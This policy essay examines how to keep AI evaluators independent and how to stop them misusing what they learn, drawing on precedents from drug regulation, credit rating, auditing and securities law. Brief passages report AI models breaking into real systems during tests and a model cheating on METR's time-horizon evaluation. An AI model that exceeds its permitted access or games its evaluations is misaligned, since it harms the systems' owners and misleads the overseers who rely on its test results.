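METR's record is fairly good evidence that it doesn't just tell Anthropic what the company wants to hear. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research (METR, 2026). METR published that review together with an updated one, which anticipated changes to the public report.

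Five months after the May criticism, Anthropic gave METR far more access. That counts against the simple version of the dependence argument, that a reviewer must be gentle to be asked back.

METR's record is limited evidence of its independence, however. Both autumn reviews criticised Anthropic's evidence but agreed with its rating. An honest reviewer would do that if the rating was right, but so would a dependent one that wanted to look tough without causing real trouble. Anthropic also has its own reason to tolerate this much criticism, because agreement from a reviewer known for finding fault is more useful to it than praise from a friendly one. It would be a harder test if METR concluded, shortly before a launch, that the risk wasn't low. The autumn reviews can't show what METR would publish then, or what would happen to its access afterwards.

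Reputation is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it depends on outsiders being able to catch mistakes. Somebody would probably notice if METR misjudged a public model, but hardly anybody could tell if it were too lenient about evidence that only its own staff and Anthropic have seen. The deeper METR's access goes, the more of its work relies on evidence that outsiders can't check. METR has warned that its assessment of four companies early in 2026 didn't amount to robust accountability. Some proposals would have governments license evaluators.

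Even a somewhat dependent reviewer can be useful, because a company has to look through its own records before showing them to anyone. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

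## Rules that limit what testers may do with what they learn

METR's agreements with developers mostly control what it may publish. But a tester can exploit a secret without telling anyone, for example by selling shares before bad news comes out, or by breaking into a foreign network through a flaw that a model found. Other fields have separate rules, most of them adopted after a scandal, about what people with secret knowledge may own, whom they may work for and how they may use what they know.

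### Drug reviewers and their shares

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, and one decision can double or halve a small company's share price. Federal ethics rules bar FDA staff who must file financial disclosure reports from owning shares in any company that makes at least 10% of its sales from products the agency regulates. The ban also covers their spouses and minor children. More junior staff may keep small holdings. Companies also give the FDA their manufacturing secrets. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime for anyone who learns such a secret through the agency's work to reveal it or use it "to his own advantage".

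Despite these rules, Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, looked up pending decisions in an internal database and traded on them between 2006 and 2011. He made more than $3.7 million through accounts in other people's names, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison in 2012.

A similar rule for AI testers would have to cover shares in every developer, because a strong result for one company is bad news for its rivals. The 10% threshold would work badly because it would catch Anthropic but might miss companies such as Google and Microsoft that also have large older businesses. A list of named companies would be simpler. The rule would also be expensive for recruits from the laboratories, who may own a lot of stock. People who held shares before a company went public often can't sell for several months, and would have to stay off that company's evaluations until they could.

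### Credit ratings paid for by the rated

Companies pay agencies to rate their bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many bonds backed by risky mortgages. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

Rule 17g-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) now forbids a credit rating agency to rate a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous year. Analysts can't own securities in the companies they rate or negotiate fees with those companies. For complex debt, the issuer must also give other agencies the information it gave the one it hired, so that they can publish unsolicited ratings. They have rarely done so, because nobody pays them for it.

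AI testing couldn't adopt the 10% limit as it stands. A tester with five customers paying equal fees gets 20% of its revenue from each, and it would need at least eleven such customers to bring each one's share below 10%. There are hardly that many frontier developers, so the limit would exclude almost every firm that depends on their fees.

Developers are nevertheless paying evaluators more often. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). After criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc,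 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A ban on fees that depend on results is useful, but an evaluator can still worry about losing next year's contract.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a neutral body accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. Developers would no longer choose their own auditors, which matters more than changing who pays them. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a similar system for rating complex debt, but the final law only told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. The Federation's system would be optional for developers, so those with the most to hide might stay out.

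### Auditors, and the inspectors who audit them

Shortly before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning more from selling it consulting and other services than from auditing it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling their clients services such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. It also requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or chief financial officer, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year. Separate SEC rules forbid auditors from owning shares in a client.

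The Act also created a board to inspect samples of auditors' work. From 2015, people who had moved from the board to the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then revisited those audits to improve the paperwork. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Sarbanes-Oxley's one-year rule applied to auditors who joined a client, but not to inspectors who joined an auditor.

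An AI tester who joins a developer could do the same with held-out questions. If testers had to wait a year before joining any company whose unreleased model they had handled, most of this knowledge would be out of date by then, since a developer that releases a model every 90 days would have released about four more. But testing organisations already struggle to match developers' pay, and such a rule would make their jobs even less attractive.

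A ban on selling other services would affect firms such as Gray Swan, which tests models and also sells a filter to protect them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, asks for a similar rule, that evaluators working inside a developer should have no other significant business with the company. Changing reviewers every five years seems less useful for now, because few people have done this work for that long.

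### Deciding when a government may use what it finds

The rules so far mainly deal with private gain. Governments also need a rule for when their own testers find something their spies could use. The closest precedent is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which US agencies follow when they discover an undisclosed software flaw. "Equities" means the interests of the different agencies.

The government published the current charter in November 2017. The agency that finds a flaw recommends either telling the manufacturer or keeping the flaw secret for spying or law enforcement. The NSA, which runs the secretariat, informs the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they have an interest and agree with the recommendation. If they disagree, their experts have another seven business days to look for a compromise. A board drawn from ten departments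 and agencies then decides, by a vote if necessary. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how valuable it is for intelligence. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year.

An earlier version of the process already existed when the NSA kept a Windows flaw secret and reportedly used it for more than five years. Somebody stole the attack code. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code in April, and in May a worm called WannaCry used it to disrupt hospitals in Britain and companies around the world. Many victims hadn't yet installed the fix. The NSA could have caused this harm even if it was right that nobody else would discover the flaw, because the thieves stole the code instead.

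Agreements with foreign partners can also exempt a flaw from the process. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but didn't say how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it usually discloses flaws.

The process works best for problems that somebody can fix, such as a flaw in a router. An AI evaluation might instead find that a new model is good at breaking into routers, and the process applies less well there because nobody can fix that.

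| What the test reveals | Who can fix it | Sensible default | What should need a board's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in somebody's software | Usually the manufacturer | Report it at once | Keeping it secret, for a fixed number of weeks |
| A way past a model's safeguards | The developer, although it may also work on other companies' models | Tell every developer affected | Using it to get forbidden help from a public model |
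| A dangerous general ability, such as attacking networks unaided | Nobody, but defenders can prepare | Warn defenders before the model's release | Using the unreleased model, or new methods learned from it, against a real target |

Under the table's defaults, the board would not have to review most software flaws. A model can find thousands, more than a committee could debate. If agencies automatically reported every flaw unless somebody asked to keep it secret, the board would hear only the contested cases.

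A dangerous ability needs a different procedure. Suppose government testers discover that an unreleased model can take over a certain kind of power station. They would record the finding and tell the developer and the agency that protects power stations. They would not tell the government staff who attack foreign networks until a board had decided whether those staff could use the finding. Keeping testers and attackers separate would be hardest inside the NSA, where the same experts may do both jobs.

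The board would need a chairman from outside the NSA and members from agencies whose main task is defence, such as the one that protects civilian networks. Even then, it might not be very independent. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that a review staffed by the intelligence agencies and influenced by the industry would be no better than relying on company executives. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence, so a determined president could probably get the answer he wanted from any such board. Reporting each approval to the intelligence committees in Congress would at least inform somebody outside the executive branch.

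The review would have to be faster than the one for software flaws. The steps before the existing board meets can take 13 business days, and a 30-day loan of a model contains only about 21 business days. If the board failed to decide before the loan ended, that should count as a refusal. Otherwise an agency that wanted to use the model would benefit from delay.

Permissions should also expire sooner, after 60 or 90 days. A Chinese open-weight model matched some of Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying abilities about four months after Mythos was announced. An annual review would have left the government's decision in place for eight months after anyone could download a similar model. Annual review is reasonable for a stock of secret flaws, because Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders would rediscover about 5.7% of them within a year.

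Intelligence officials could object that rival governments accept no such restrictions, and that people might die if the board were slow to approve using a model to stop an attack. An emergency exception could prevent such delays, provided officials had to justify each use afterwards. The agency shouldn't need the board's approval to attack its own networks to find their weaknesses.

A simpler rule would forbid the government from using a borrowed model for anything except testing, unless the developer agreed. The agencies would lose little, because they can buy the model once it is on sale and negotiate openly for early use. The rule would also encourage developers to lend their best models, since Executive Order 14409 promises them protection on "use" but doesn't define it. It wouldn't cover what analysts remember after returning the model, so a board would still have to decide when they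 could use any new attack methods they had learned.

### Trading on a test result

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, so unpublished test results for its next model can now be inside information. Evaluators of Google's or Meta's models already faced this problem, but it is more serious with Anthropic because its models are most of its business.

American law has no single definition of an insider. The main rule against insider trading, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, bans fraud in buying or selling securities, and the courts have worked out how that applies to trading on confidential information. A company's directors and staff can't trade on important facts that it hasn't published, and neither can outsiders who work for it in confidence, such as its lawyers. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1997, the ban has also covered anyone who trades on confidential information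 in breach of a duty to its source.

The SEC says that anyone who agrees to keep information confidential takes on a duty not to trade on it. On that view, the duty covers the six METR staff inside Anthropic and a bounty hunter who signed a non-disclosure agreement. In 2009, a federal judge disagreed in the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban, ruling that a promise to keep information secret does not include a promise not to trade on it. An appeals court set the ruling aside without settling the question. A careful evaluation contract would therefore ban trading explicitly.

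The STOCK Act, a 2012 law, gives federal employees a duty not to trade on what they learn at work. It would cover a CAISI tester who evaluated a Chinese company's model without a contract with the company.

A fact has to be important enough that a reasonable investor would care. For uncertain events, courts consider both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. If a bad safety review had a 30% chance of delaying a launch, and a delay would cut the share price by 10%, the expected drop would be 3%. Many investors would want to know about that. A model's score on one obscure puzzle probably wouldn't be important enough.

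It is also illegal to tip somebody off in return for a personal benefit, even if the benefit is only the pleasure of making a gift to a relative or friend. The person who receives the tip can't trade on it either if they know where it came from. Someone who carelessly mentions a score has usually broken only a confidentiality agreement.

Testers may break insider trading law even if they only trade shares in companies other than the one they tested. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, an executive at a drug company, liable for insider trading because he bought options in a similar company after learning that his employer was about to be sold. By the same logic, a tester who learned that OpenAI's next model was far ahead of its rivals could be liable for betting against Anthropic.

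The law puts fewer limits on selling early access to one's own research. Until 2013, Thomson Reuters sold high-speed traders a two-second head start on the University of Michigan's consumer confidence survey. It stopped under pressure from New York's attorney general, although no court had ruled the practice illegal. The organisers of a benchmark that tests only public models could perhaps sell a hedge fund early access to their scores, though publishing them to everyone at once would be fairer.

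Evaluators' published policies mostly cover owning shares, as Apollo Research's rule does, although METR also warns its staff about prediction markets. The AI Evaluator Forum asks evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, but none of its five conditions mentions trading. A ban on owning shares wouldn't stop someone who had seen a bad result from betting that the price would fall. Investment banks keep lists of companies whose shares their staff can't trade, and require approval for other trades. Testers could do the same, but someone determined could get around these rules by using other people's accounts, as Liang did.

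### What AI laws and bills require

The European Union has the most detailed rules. California's main law relies on developers' disclosures, and the strongest bill in Congress would put government testers inside the companies.

| Rules | Use of findings | Conflicts of interest | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its detailed rules | Authorities must delete data once they no longer need it for the original purpose | The Commission weighs an expert's ownership ties and recent contracts | The Act's article on evaluations doesn't require the results to be public |
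| California's SB 53 | The state may pass incident reports to other authorities, including the federal government | No test of an outside evaluator's independence | Developers publish results and the extent of outside testing, with some redactions |
| US SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous model | Government staff do the testing, so developers don't pay them | The sponsors promise more transparency from developers |

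Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the EU's AI Office can test a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is obeying the law, if it can't tell otherwise, or to investigate serious risks across the Union. A developer that refuses access can be fined. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says access may extend to everything the developer's employees can use, including a model's weights and source code.

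When the Commission picks an outside expert for this work, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the past 12 months. The people with the most experience of testing frontier models usually have such contracts, and the regulation doesn't automatically exclude them. Members of the EU's scientific panel face a firmer rule. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them, during their term, from working for a developer or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Their declarations of interest, which must cover close family, are published.

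The rules are weaker on where experts work afterwards. If a developer faces a fine, its outside lawyers and technical experts may see other parties' secrets in the case file. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. The same regulation has no such rule for the experts who tested the model, although they remain bound by professional secrecy.

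*Article 78* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires authorities to protect trade secrets and to request only data that is "strictly necessary". The duty of confidentiality doesn't stop them from issuing warnings. They can also share secrets with regulators in other countries that guarantee adequate confidentiality, but the article doesn't require those regulators to promise anything about how they will use the secrets.

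Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators must meet a high standard of necessity while a company can often block disclosure just by calling something confidential. But the "strictly necessary" standard applies to what authorities request, not to what they disclose. The July 2026 regulation also addresses part of the criticism by letting the Commission make a company justify each confidentiality claim in cases that could lead to a fine, and overrule a claim after giving the company a week to object. Those provisions don't cover ordinary evaluations, so the criticism is still partly valid there.

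California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", as Mayer Brown (2025) summarises it. It doesn't require them to involve any, though an earlier draft would have made annual outside audits compulsory from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. Developers can remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

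*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, supports the law's approach of letting companies design their own safety measures while giving government the means to check their claims. It says California needs a stronger set of evaluators to make this work. The report also discloses job changes that illustrate how people move around this small field. Since working on it, one contributor has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives developers' reports under the law.

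In September 2026 California passed two further laws, which set standards for "independent verification organizations" and create a register of evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, adds that Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the leading companies. The Massachusetts Senate voted to go further and require independent testing of the most capable models. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House version doesn't include this requirement and that the bill dies if the two chambers can't agree by 5 January.

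The federal SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally or released them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three current bills, though most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The other two, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent organisations.

Government evaluators avoid the credit-rating problem, but how they use what they learn matters more because they would work for the same government as the NSA. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises strong oversight and due process, but doesn't mention limits on what the government may do with the findings. Much of the new power would go to CAISI, whose staff had reportedly been asked to answer informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center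 for AI safety are reporting* (2026) also said that CAISI had no permanent leader. An embedded evaluator who can see everything inside a company should probably have a clearer chain of command.

### Sealed tests and access logs

Some misuse is easier to prevent with technology than with rules. The simplest measure is to give the test questions to a third party that neither builds models nor takes money from model developers. NIST, for example, launched a platform in July 2026 that grades models on data only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If a body like this had owned FrontierMath, OpenAI would not have had the solutions. But testers still have to send the questions to a closed model, which usually runs on its developer's servers.

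A secure enclave could let a tester run a test without showing the developer the questions or getting a copy of the model. An enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts whatever it is working on, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer and the tester first agree on a program to run the test, and the chip produces a signed statement proving that it is running only that program. The developer then sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted, and the program releases only what they agreed on, such as a score.

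In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could extract secrets from several leading types of enclave with less than $1,000 of equipment. The machine should therefore be in a building that neither side controls.

A sealed test can also hide too much from the tester. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed widely depending on how it counted the model's cheating. If an enclave had returned only one of those estimates, METR would have had no reason to doubt it. Sealed tests suit fixed questions with clear answers much better than open-ended work in which testers need to read what the model did. Even when a test is sealed, whoever receives the score has inside information.

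Access logs record who used a model, when and for what. EU rules allow the Commission to make a developer switch off its own logging during a test, because the log could reveal the questions. This is reasonable, but it removes a record that might expose misuse by an evaluator, so somebody else needs to keep one. One way to guard against tampering is to store a digital fingerprint of the previous entry with each new entry. If anyone later changes an old entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. An inspector who holds a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change without having watched the test.

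Logs work best against misuse of the model itself, such as an analyst running an unreleased model against a foreign network. They can't be used to detect that a tester who was authorised to see a score told a relative about it.

### Secrecy and checks on the evaluator

Secrecy stops attackers from copying a dangerous method, developers from training on the questions, and competitors from getting a company's research for free. But secrecy also makes it very hard to discover when an evaluator made a mistake, was lenient with a friend, or used a finding for its own purposes. DARPA could avoid much of this trade-off because it wanted people to use the systems its contest produced. An evaluator that finds a method for getting help with a biological weapon should not publish it, even to prove that the evaluator was honest.

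Most secrets don't need to last as long as that one. Testers can usually publish a score when the model is released, and a software flaw once people have installed the fix. Benchmark organisers can publish old questions when they retire them. An agency rarely needs to keep secret how many evaluations it has carried out, who did them or what interests those people declared. The AI Evaluator Forum similarly wants redactions to be temporary and to protect only a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. It also wants several evaluators to examine each company and to be free to say where they disagree, which would help readers judge a conclusion whose evidence they can't see.

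When information has to stay secret, a second reviewer can check the first reviewer's work. The EU's procedure for case files is a useful model. A few named outside experts see the unredacted documents and can't pass them on, even to the company that hired them. A small group could examine METR's redacted evidence about Anthropic in the same way. It could also examine the NSA's test results if its members had clearances, as under the proposal for outside assessors. Each extra reader could leak the material, but three reviewers add much less risk than the 40 or so organisations that were allowed to use Mythos Preview.

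An evaluator can also prove later that it didn't soften a report under pressure. Before the developer sees the report, the evaluator publishes a digital fingerprint of the text, which reveals nothing about the contents. Years later, once the report can be published without harm, the evaluator releases the original, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. A match wouldn't show whether the report was right. If the evaluator never released the original, outsiders couldn't check it, but they would know that a report existed and could ask for it.

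The hardest question is who decides what must stay secret. Anthropic chose what to remove from METR's November assessment, and the NSA's director can keep the agency's own test results classified. Both may have good reasons for secrecy, but both have an interest in the decision. The EU can overrule a company in some cases. In the United States, the usual way to challenge government secrecy is a lawsuit like Protect Democracy's, but judges seldom overrule officials who say that disclosure would harm national security.
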